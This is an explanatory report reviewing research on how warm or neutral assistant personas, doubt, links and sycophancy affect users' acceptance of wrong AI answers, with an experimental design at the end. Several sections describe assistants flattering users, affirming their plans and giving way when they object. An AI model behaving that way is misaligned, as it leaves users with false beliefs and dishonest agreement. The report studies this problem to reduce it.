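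Anthropic has reported the same tension in its own models. In late 2025, it had them continue old conversations in which earlier versions of Claude might have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. The company attributes the difference to a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. Yet Opus 4.5 did very well in a different test of sycophancy over long conversations, so the trade-off may depend on the situation.

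Training that directly targets sycophancy looks more promising. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems in which users pushed back or gave one-sided accounts. Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. It also didn't report whether Opus 4.7 was as warm as Opus 4.6.

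### More wrong answers, or more acceptance?

Training a model to be warm could increase over-reliance because the model may give more wrong answers and users may accept a larger share of them. If people asked an assistant 1,000 questions, the neutral version might get 200 wrong and the warm version 270, a rise close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the warm manner raised agreement with wrong answers from roughly 35% to 53% and with right answers from roughly 75% to 85%.

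| Assistant | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 200 | 70 | 600 |
| Same answers, warm manner | 200 | 106 | 680 |
| Warm model's answers, neutral manner | 270 | 95 | 548 |
| Warm model's answers, warm manner | 270 | 143 | 621 |

Users accept 73 more wrong answers from the fully warm assistant than from the neutral one. Of these, 25 come from the model's extra errors alone and 36 from users' greater willingness to accept what it says. The remaining 12 come from the two combined, because users are also more willing to accept the extra errors.

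An experiment that holds the answers fixed measures only the difference between the first two rows. In that comparison, the warm manner leads users to accept 80 more right answers and 36 more wrong ones, which might be worthwhile if the errors are minor. When the answers change too, users accept 21 more right answers and 73 more wrong ones.

How much each effect contributes is uncertain, because the numbers come from different models and questions and the acceptance estimates are imprecise. If people accepted 37% of the warm assistant's wrong answers, the low end of Yazan and colleagues' interval, the total would be 100 instead of 143, and most of the increase would come from the model's extra errors.

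The remedy depends on which effect is at work. Presenting the warm model's answers in a neutral manner would reduce the accepted errors from 143 to 95, but the model would still get 270 questions wrong. To get back to 200 wrong answers, the developer would have to undo or correct the training that changed the answers. Training the neutral version to be colder would probably leave it with about 200 wrong answers, as long as it responded to the training as Qwen-32b and GPT-4o did.

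## Which evidence applies to current AI assistants?

Many of the chatbot experiments used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion used formulas that could not hold a conversation. Some of the results should still last. People tend to move only about a third of the way towards advice, and a new model doesn't change that habit. The number of errors that warmth training adds depends on the model, so researchers would have to measure it again for each new one. Results about how people respond to machines depend on both, so they can go out of date when the machines improve or when people get used to them.

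### Five questions to ask of a study

How far a result carries over depends on how closely the study resembled ordinary use.

1. What kind of system gave the advice? A formula gives a number without reasons, so people can judge it only by its label and its record. An assistant explains itself, and the explanation can matter. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on models that adapt to their users, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.
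2. Did people hold a live conversation or read a single message? In a conversation the user can object, and the assistant can change its advice to suit her.
3. Could the advice be wrong, and did the researchers know when it was? If they didn't, they could measure influence but not over-reliance.
4. Did people make a real decision or only rate the adviser? Ratings predict behaviour weakly.
5. How long did people use the system? The appeal of a persona may fade, and habits such as not checking take time to form.

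The third question matters most for over-reliance, and it is where the most realistic studies do worst.

### A live conversation about real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, published in November 2026, Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97. They asked each person how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some people discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant acting as an adviser, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including the advisers.

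People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), so the average rating of the AI was higher than about 82% of the ratings of humans. They also found the AI more convincing. It affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. But donations did not differ detectably, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

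This is only weak evidence that the AI's advice had no effect. A rough calculation from the published test suggests that the advice could have lowered donations by up to £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or raised them by up to £1. Maier and colleagues calculate that the data are only 2.4 times as likely if the advice had no effect as if it had one.

The two kinds of adviser may have had similar effects because they gave similar advice. When the AI suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. But when the researchers gave the model the same decision outside a conversation, it donated the full £97 all 20 times, even when they had set it up as an adviser. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to what users already had in mind. Anyone who had tested it only with single messages would have wrongly expected it to urge users to donate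 everything.

It is also hard to measure how much people trust an adviser who approves of their plans. If a woman intends to give £20 and the AI calls that generous, she will probably give £20 whether she trusts it completely or ignores it. The approval might still lead her to stop deliberating early, but the experiment can't show whether that would be a mistake, because there is no correct amount to give.

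The human advisers were also ordinary participants, who wrote about 65 words per conversation while the AI wrote 525. The AI gave more facts about the charity and more often explained its recommendations. People may therefore have had good reason to rate it higher, and the gap in trust says little about the AI's label or its manner. (Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the donation results were the same among those who did.)

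### Following advice over weeks

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tracked people for longer. They asked 2,302 adults in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships, and contacted them again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information about them and 73.6% when it didn't. The rate stayed above 60% even when the advice was for something consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse.

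These figures are self-reported and may be too high. In the control group, who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some people may count doing something they already intended to do as following advice, or may give the answer they think the researchers expect.

Even if the reports are accurate, they don't show over-reliance. The researchers screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, and they estimate that only 0.09% of replies would have been potentially harmful without the screening. They also found no sign that the model gave more harmful advice when the stakes were higher. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people did not become more selective as the stakes rose, but people who followed the advice equally often may have judged it correctly. The trial does suggest that many people would also act on bad advice from a chatbot, since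 few seem to hold back when a decision is important.

Luettgau and colleagues also say they saw no evidence of algorithm aversion, but their trial couldn't have detected it because there was no human adviser to compare with the AI. A human adviser might have persuaded 90% of people, or 50%.

The trial did not vary the model's manner, so its evidence about flattery is only suggestive. The model's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people followed it more often when the model had flattered them more. The flattery may not be the cause, because someone who is keen to change may both attract more praise and act on more advice. More experienced chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to follow the advice, which gives little support to the hope that people will become warier with practice.

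### Four weeks with a warm or cold persona

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a long test of personas. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's manner by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity as it processed text. They used five strengths, which made the model range from cold and formal to what they call "relationship-seeking". The middle strength left the model unchanged, and at the warm end it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

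On scales from 0 to 100, people found the two warm settings 7.4 points more engaging than the two cold ones, but no more helpful (a difference of 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3). They relied on the warm settings slightly more, by 2.7 points. The reliance measure combined two statements, about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance. The researchers assigned half of the participants to discuss their emotions and personal lives and half to discuss politics, and the personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points.

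In the first session, people found the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The warm settings had become less engaging to them, and the cold ones more so. A company that tests a neutral persona for one afternoon may therefore overestimate how much its users will miss the old, warm one.

Some other effects appeared only after repeated conversations. Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel study in which 1,506 people used the AI only once. A month later, warmth had no detectable effect on their desire for future AI companionship. Among people who talked with the AI regularly for four weeks, warmth raised that desire by 5.8 points.

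The coldest setting had its own drawback. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and invited them to say goodbye to the AI, for no extra pay. Overall, 44% did so. The rate was highest for the moderately warm setting, but it was also raised at the cold end. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. These may have been only a few dozen people, and the trial doesn't explain their reaction. Perhaps a formal reply to a goodbye felt like a rebuff.

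Moderate warmth also produced the most attachment, while the warmest setting put some people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 fell between the unchanged setting and the moderately warm one. If a company kept making such an assistant warmer, attachment might therefore rise at first and then fall.

The trial can't show that a warm manner alone raised reliance. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score was 37% at a setting colder than any in the trial and 89% at one warmer than any in the trial. At the trial's warm settings, the model probably agreed with people more as well as sounding friendlier, as the models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did after warmth training. The researchers also didn't record whether the advice people acted on was right. Participants discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the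 AI each week, and the researchers plan to publish those results separately. The results could show whether a warm persona changes decisions after weeks of contact.

### A neutral voice

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI also compared chatbot manners over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some typed to the ordinary version, while others spoke to a version with either a neutral, professional voice or an engaging voice that expressed more emotion.

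Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. On a five-point scale, dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging one. These advantages disappeared among people who used the chatbot more each day. Heavier users of the neutral voice also socialised less, and reported more problematic use, than heavier users of text.

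This comparison is between the neutral voice and text, so it doesn't show that a neutral manner is worse for heavy users than an engaging one. People also chose how long to talk, so those who were withdrawing from their friends may have used the chatbot more as a result. People spent longest with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text). If longer use does harm, the engaging voice could do some of its harm that way, and holding time constant would hide it. Fang and colleagues measured how dependent people felt, not whether they accepted wrong answers, so the trial is relevant to over-reliance only if emotional dependence makes people check answers less.

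### What people do with a real assistant

Trials pay people to talk to a chatbot, and the volunteers may have no pressing problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real use in *Who's in Charge?* They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their personal values.

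Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might badly distort a user's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Roughly 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Another 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to tell the assistant.

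When the assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality, it most often did so by validating what the user already believed. False precision was the next most common way, such as giving exact odds for something nobody could know. The assistant rarely invented things outright. Users mostly asked for the validation and built on it, and few tested it against other evidence. This supports the view that the content of a reply deserves more attention than its tone, although emphatic language often accompanied the validation.

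The study also provides some evidence on whether people rely on an assistant because they feel close to it or because they see it as an authority. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users were emotionally attached to the AI, and also when they treated it as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor. These were the largest of the four associations examined. If attachment and deference both contribute to harm, a neutral persona might weaken the attachment while users still treat the AI as an authority. But people in a crisis may be more likely to become attached, to defer and to come to harm, and records of conversations can't distinguish between these explanations.

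Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A company that judged its persona by these ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as OpenAI suspects it did with its withdrawn update.

These percentages don't measure over-reliance in general. A user who accepts a wrong date for a battle has relied on the assistant too much, but the classification would treat that as a mild case at most. The classification also covered one conversation at a time, so it would miss someone who gradually stopped checking the assistant's answers over several months.

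### Grading the evidence

The table grades each body of evidence by how well it carries over to someone using a current assistant for advice.

| Evidence | System | Live conversation | Known errors in the advice | Outcome | Length of use | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and estimates (Dietvorst and colleagues, Logg and colleagues) | Simple formulas | No | Some | Choices and estimates, often for money | One session | Weakly |
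| Meta-analyses of AI and human advisers | Mostly older than ChatGPT | Varies | Often no information | Ratings and behaviour | Varies | Weakly |
| Flight simulators and mammograms | Alerts and short labels | No | Yes | Simulated work | One session | Partly, for failures to check |
| Chatbots with planted errors (Shaw and Nave, Qazi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Partly | Yes | Puzzles and written cases | One session | Fairly well |
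| Warm and neutral chatbots (Yazan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and others) | Recent language models | Mostly | In some studies | Answers, judgements and ratings | One session | Fairly well, for the effect of manner |
| Warmth training (Ibrahim and colleagues, Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o and open models | No | Yes | Model accuracy, no users | None | Partly, and needs repeating on new models |
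| Donation advice (Maier and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5.5 | Yes | No right answer | Real money | About four minutes | Well for trust, not for errors |
| Trials over weeks (Luettgau and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues) | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Not scored | Mostly people's own reports | One talk with a later follow-up, or four weeks of use | Well for attachment, not for errors |
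| Claude conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Judged by a model | Real decisions, partly visible | One conversation at a time | Well for which harms occur, not for their causes |

A low grade doesn't mean that a result is wrong. Logg and colleagues' experiments remain among the cleanest tests of how a source label affects people, but they provide little evidence about how someone will respond to an adviser that argues back. The ten-country study of human-like design is stronger than most on conversation and sample size, but it too lasted one session, and it didn't test how people respond to wrong advice.

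No experiment in the table counts accepted errors over more than a single session. Any claim about how a persona affects over-reliance in the long run therefore has to combine single-session results with trials that last for weeks but don't count errors, and the combination can support opposite predictions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of warmth faded over four weeks, so its effect on people's acceptance of wrong answers might fade too. But people also grew sadder each week about their conversations ending, and more so with the warm settings, so the effect might grow.

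### When errors become rare

The experiments also differ from ordinary use in how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong half the time in Yazan and colleagues' fact-checking experiment and 12% of the time in Skitka's flight simulator. Current assistants are wrong far less often than that on many everyday questions.

One practical reason for planting so many wrong answers is that experiments with rarer errors need many more answers in total. Yazan and colleagues' estimates imply a rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 35% to 53%. To detect that difference, an experiment would need about 115 wrong answers in each group, even if every answer were independent. That means 230 answers per group if half of the advice is wrong, and more than 3,800 if 3% is wrong. But participants who keep meeting errors may become more suspicious than ordinary users, in which case the experiments underestimate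 how readily people accept a rare mistake.

When an assistant makes fewer errors, following it is right more often and checking it is less useful. Suppose a woman asks an older assistant 100 questions and it gets 10 wrong. She checks half of the answers, catches 5 of the errors and accepts the other 5. A newer assistant gets only 1 of the 100 wrong, so she stops checking and accepts that error. Her over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong answers she accepts, has doubled from 50% to 100%, but she ends up with 1 mistake instead of 5.

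She would be worse off if she had been checking more than 90 of the older assistant's answers, if she now asked more than five times as many questions, or if she began to trust the newer one with matters where one mistake could do serious harm. The last possibility seems the most worrying, because people naturally give more important tasks to a system that has worked well for them.

A user who stops checking an assistant's answers isn't necessarily careless, since she might now spend hours checking for each error she finds. That much checking could be worthwhile for a drug dose or a clause in a lease, but not for the year a film came out. However, people pay less attention to systems that rarely fail, so she risks no longer checking anything, including the drug dose.

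It is hard to predict which questions an assistant is likely to get wrong, so users can't easily check only those. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But the questions came in groups of four close variants, and on average those five models answered all the variants correctly every time in only 86% of the groups.

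A right answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the assistant will get a similar question right. A question's difficulty isn't a reliable guide either, because the same models can solve advanced mathematics problems. The best five models did succeed at least once in every group, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently. Asking a question again in a new conversation should then expose some errors, because the answers will disagree, but it won't expose errors that the model makes every time.

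The exam doesn't measure how often AI gives wrong everyday advice. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had failed in testing, so typical questions may be easier for AI. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and such questions matter little to someone asking about a job offer.

When an assistant rarely makes errors, a persona that makes users generally wary will mostly lead them to reject right answers. If an assistant is right 97% of the time and a colder manner led people to reject its answers at random, that manner would do more harm than good unless an error was more than 30 times as harmful as losing a right answer.

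This calculation assumes that mistakes are rare, which is more plausible for factual answers than for personal advice. ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed people's plans in 87% of the donation conversations, and plans in general are not right that often. A user who has seen an assistant answer hundreds of factual questions correctly might reasonably come to trust it, then ask it about a quarrel with her sister. But she can infer little from its record on facts about whether it will take her side too easily.

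## What can a persona designer change, and how should the result be tested?

Besides changing an assistant's warmth, a designer can have it link to its sources, express uncertainty, or keep to its answer when a user objects. The interface can also prompt people to think about a question before it shows them the assistant's answer. Any of these changes might lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but a change is worth making only if the errors it prevents outweigh the right answers it leads people to reject.

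### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious language model, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers appeared alone, and others had a short explanation, three links, or both. The table gives the share of people who agreed with the model. The last column combines the results for right and wrong answers.

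| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(With nothing added, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

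An explanation made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is what a designer should want.

Links alone did best in this experiment, where the model was wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would answer about 71% of questions correctly with links alone and 77% with links and an explanation. Adding the explanation would help once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. A designer who copied the links-only format could therefore make a good assistant less useful.

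Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and only 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them, and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway, but even they got most of these questions wrong.

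The links were also better than users can expect. Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, but they cite an earlier evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which could increase over-reliance when the sources are poor.

Contradictions may also help people notice errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, so those three questions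 may have been easier for other reasons.

A designer can't add contradictions on purpose, but could stop hiding real ones. For example, an assistant might answer a question twice and show the user where the two answers disagree. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies, though their experiment didn't test this.

### Admitting doubt

How sure an assistant sounds can affect people's reliance on it far more than how friendly it sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% when it began "I'm entirely sure it's". The greetings that Zhou and colleagues tested raised reliance by less than 2% on average.

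An earlier experiment by Kim and others, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), tested how an AI's expressions of doubt affect the accuracy of people's answers. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023, and half of those answers were wrong. In two groups, half the Copilot answers began with an expression of doubt. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

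| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubts | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with doubts in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubts ("It's unclear, but…") | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt improved people's accuracy by about 15 points when the answer was wrong and did not detectably reduce it when the answer was right. The researchers had attached the doubts at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one, but the doubt probably prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the others, and searching could expose an error. In Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction and made no detectable difference.

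Within the groups, however, impersonal doubt lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the answer was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the answer was wrong. On those figures, adding impersonal doubt helps only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. For first-person doubt, the threshold is nearer 30%. These are rough numbers from an exploratory analysis, but an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time should clearly express doubt only about answers that are much more likely than average to be wrong.

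People also wanted to use the system less when it expressed doubt in the first person (2.91 on a five-point scale, down from 3.25), although they considered it about as trustworthy as before. A company that judged this wording by user satisfaction would probably reject it.

The first-person version ("I'm not sure") reduced over-reliance more than the impersonal one. Although the phrase is human-like, it did not make the system seem more human in this experiment. Designers who remove human-like language from an assistant, including the word "I", might therefore lose a useful warning.

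### Asking people to think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) changed when people saw an AI's advice instead of how it was worded. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The researchers call the last three designs "cognitive forcing" because they push people to think for themselves.

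When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best.

Over all the questions, though, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that success on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing helped people when the suggestion was wrong but made them less likely to benefit when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

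The benefits were also uneven. Participants had to find the ingredient and choose a replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% correct on the full decision, while the rise from 3% to 6% among others could easily be due to chance. Both groups improved at finding the ingredient.

In a conversation, asking for the user's answer first also creates a risk that the assistant will simply agree with it. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made more mistakes when users stated a wrong belief. An interface could avoid this by hiding the user's answer from the model until the model has replied. Few people would put up with such a step for every question, so it seems better suited to decisions about health or money than to trivia.

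In Shaw and Nave's newer puzzle experiments, rewards and immediate feedback helped people tell good advice from bad. They rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. A chatbot can't give that feedback in ordinary use because it usually can't identify its own wrong answers.

### Holding a position

An assistant's response to an objection also affects what the user ends up believing. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that her lease requires two months' notice, but she thinks it requires one. The table shows what happens if she objects and the assistant either always keeps its answer or always gives way.

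| The assistant's first answer | It always keeps its answer | It always gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Right | She hears the right answer again | She hears her own mistake confirmed |
| Wrong | She hears the wrong answer again | She hears her own right answer confirmed |

Whether an assistant should give way or stand firm when users object depends partly on how often it is right. Suppose it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and users object to 10 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Always giving way would spoil 10 right answers and correct 5 wrong ones, so standing firm would be better. An assistant that is wrong more often could do better by giving way.

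The better policy is to change an answer only when the user offers evidence or rechecking reveals a mistake. This produces more right answers and also makes a change of mind informative. The tenant learns nothing about her lease from the agreement of an assistant that gives in to everyone. If the assistant gives in only to good reasons, whether it changes its answer is evidence of whether she is right.

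In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, taking the user's side affected people's judgements far more than tone did. The experiments compared replies that agreed or disagreed from the start, so an assistant that backs down halfway through a conversation may affect people differently.

### What developers offer and say

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis in December 2025, in addition to base styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to Business Today's *OpenAI lets users fine-tune ChatGPT’s enthusiasm and tone* (2025). Some users had been complaining about the tone of the newly released GPT-5.2, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports, so a less friendly default has a commercial cost.

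According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, reducing warmth makes the assistant's tone more emotionally neutral without changing the length or completeness of its responses. Reducing enthusiasm makes it "sound calmer and more objective", but doesn't make it more objective.

OpenAI's sample replies also suggest that changing tone alone is hard. The less warm reply to a request for job interview tips recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, while the warmer reply mentions neither. These are only illustrations, but anyone comparing the two settings would need to check that the advice had stayed the same. None of the listed characteristics controls how readily ChatGPT admits doubt, cites sources or disagrees, so a user who wanted to change those behaviors would need another method, such as custom instructions.

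OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, separates tone from truth. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone to cues in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Avoiding sycophancy is another default. The February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) defined objectivity by what a response contains, which is evidence from reliable sources on factual questions and a fair account of the main views on disputed ones. Separating tone from truth is right, but the experiments on warmth training suggest that a developer can't assume its models will maintain the separation.

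In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models against these rules with 596 prompts. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the replies. No users read the replies, so the scores don't measure whether people would believe them.

The default persona also keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and one in February that made it more measured. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing. The March change could matter most for reliance, because it affected how sure the assistant sounds, and it came with improvements in accuracy. The notes include no figures on whether users then caught more or fewer errors. An August update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should treat false premises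 and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

Developers often use "reliance" to mean something other than accepting wrong advice. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. A user without any such attachment could still believe everything ChatGPT tells her. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has discouraged language that contributes to emotional reliance.

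The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the company's public statement of how Claude should act, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code need not learn to write it. This is a sensible standard for whether to depend on an assistant at all, but it is harder to apply to a single error. Nobody endorses having believed a wrong answer, though many people would endorse not checking an assistant that is nearly always right.

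Neither OpenAI's page on the settings nor its evaluation reports how often people accept wrong answers under each persona. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations looked for harm in real use but didn't compare personas. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises people to treat ChatGPT "less like a search box and more like a collaborator". This may help people get useful work out of it, but those who think of it as a collaborator might feel less responsible for checking its answers.

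### A test of manner and stance

A developer could test how its persona affects reliance by comparing four versions of one assistant: warm and steady, warm and sycophantic, neutral and steady, and neutral and sycophantic. Each participant would use only one version, as most people do at home, and would answer 16 questions, with payment based on accuracy. Every question would follow the same steps.

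1. The participant chooses between two possible answers without help.
2. The assistant gives its own answer, which the researchers have arranged to be right on 12 questions and wrong on 4. All four versions present the same facts and links.
3. The participant tells the assistant what they chose. If the two disagree, the steady assistant keeps its answer unless the participant offers evidence against it, and the sycophantic one gives way.
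4. The participant can open the links, search the web or ask more questions, and then gives a final answer.

Cases where the assistant's first answer is right are as important to the test as cases where it is wrong. If the first answer were always wrong, giving way to users who disagreed would look like a safety feature, because it would only confirm people who were right.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
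|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | How often participants give the assistant's answer when its last position is wrong |
| Rejection of right advice | How often participants give a different answer when its last position is right |
| Verification | Links opened and searches made before the final answer, recorded by the browser |
| Perceived objectivity | Ratings of how impartial the assistant is, separate from its honesty, warmth and competence |

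The sycophantic and steady versions will differ in how often they end on the right position, so the researchers should also report how many final answers were right. The two steady versions give the cleanest comparison of warm and neutral manners because their advice rarely changes.

Recording what people do is worthwhile because their own reports may not match it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants clicked on links for about a third of the answers, but reported basing their final answer on their own reading of the sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading link titles as reading the sources.

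The test also needs a group that doesn't see the AI's answers. In the same experiment, people in such a group gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time, and without that baseline this agreement would have looked like reliance. Another group should see the advice without choosing an answer first, since choosing one may change how people treat advice.

The timing of questions about perceived objectivity may affect the results. Asking at the start may put people on their guard, but if researchers wait until the end, people may call the assistant impartial because it has already convinced them. Researchers could ask a random half of participants after the first reply and the rest at the end, then see whether the timing matters.

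The neutral version must seem neutral to users. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiments rated even the neutral chatbots as fairly warm, so designers should test the wording on other people and revise it until they rate its warmth below the midpoint of the scale. Independent raters should also confirm that the warm and neutral replies make the same claims with the same confidence and are equally easy to read.

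Factual questions have clear answers, but they may not cover the subjects on which assistants flatter people most. Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A second set of questions could use personal disputes on which a panel of outsiders almost unanimously agreed, though a panel can be wrong.

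### How many people the test needs

Suppose 50% of people accept a wrong answer from the warm assistant and 45% accept it from the neutral one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the "power" of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each person makes one decision, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

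where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,560.

| Acceptance of wrong advice falls from 50% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 36% | about 190 |
| 40% | about 385 |
| 45% | about 1,560 |
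| 48% | about 9,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. An experiment with about 200 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, and most wording changes are likely to have smaller effects.

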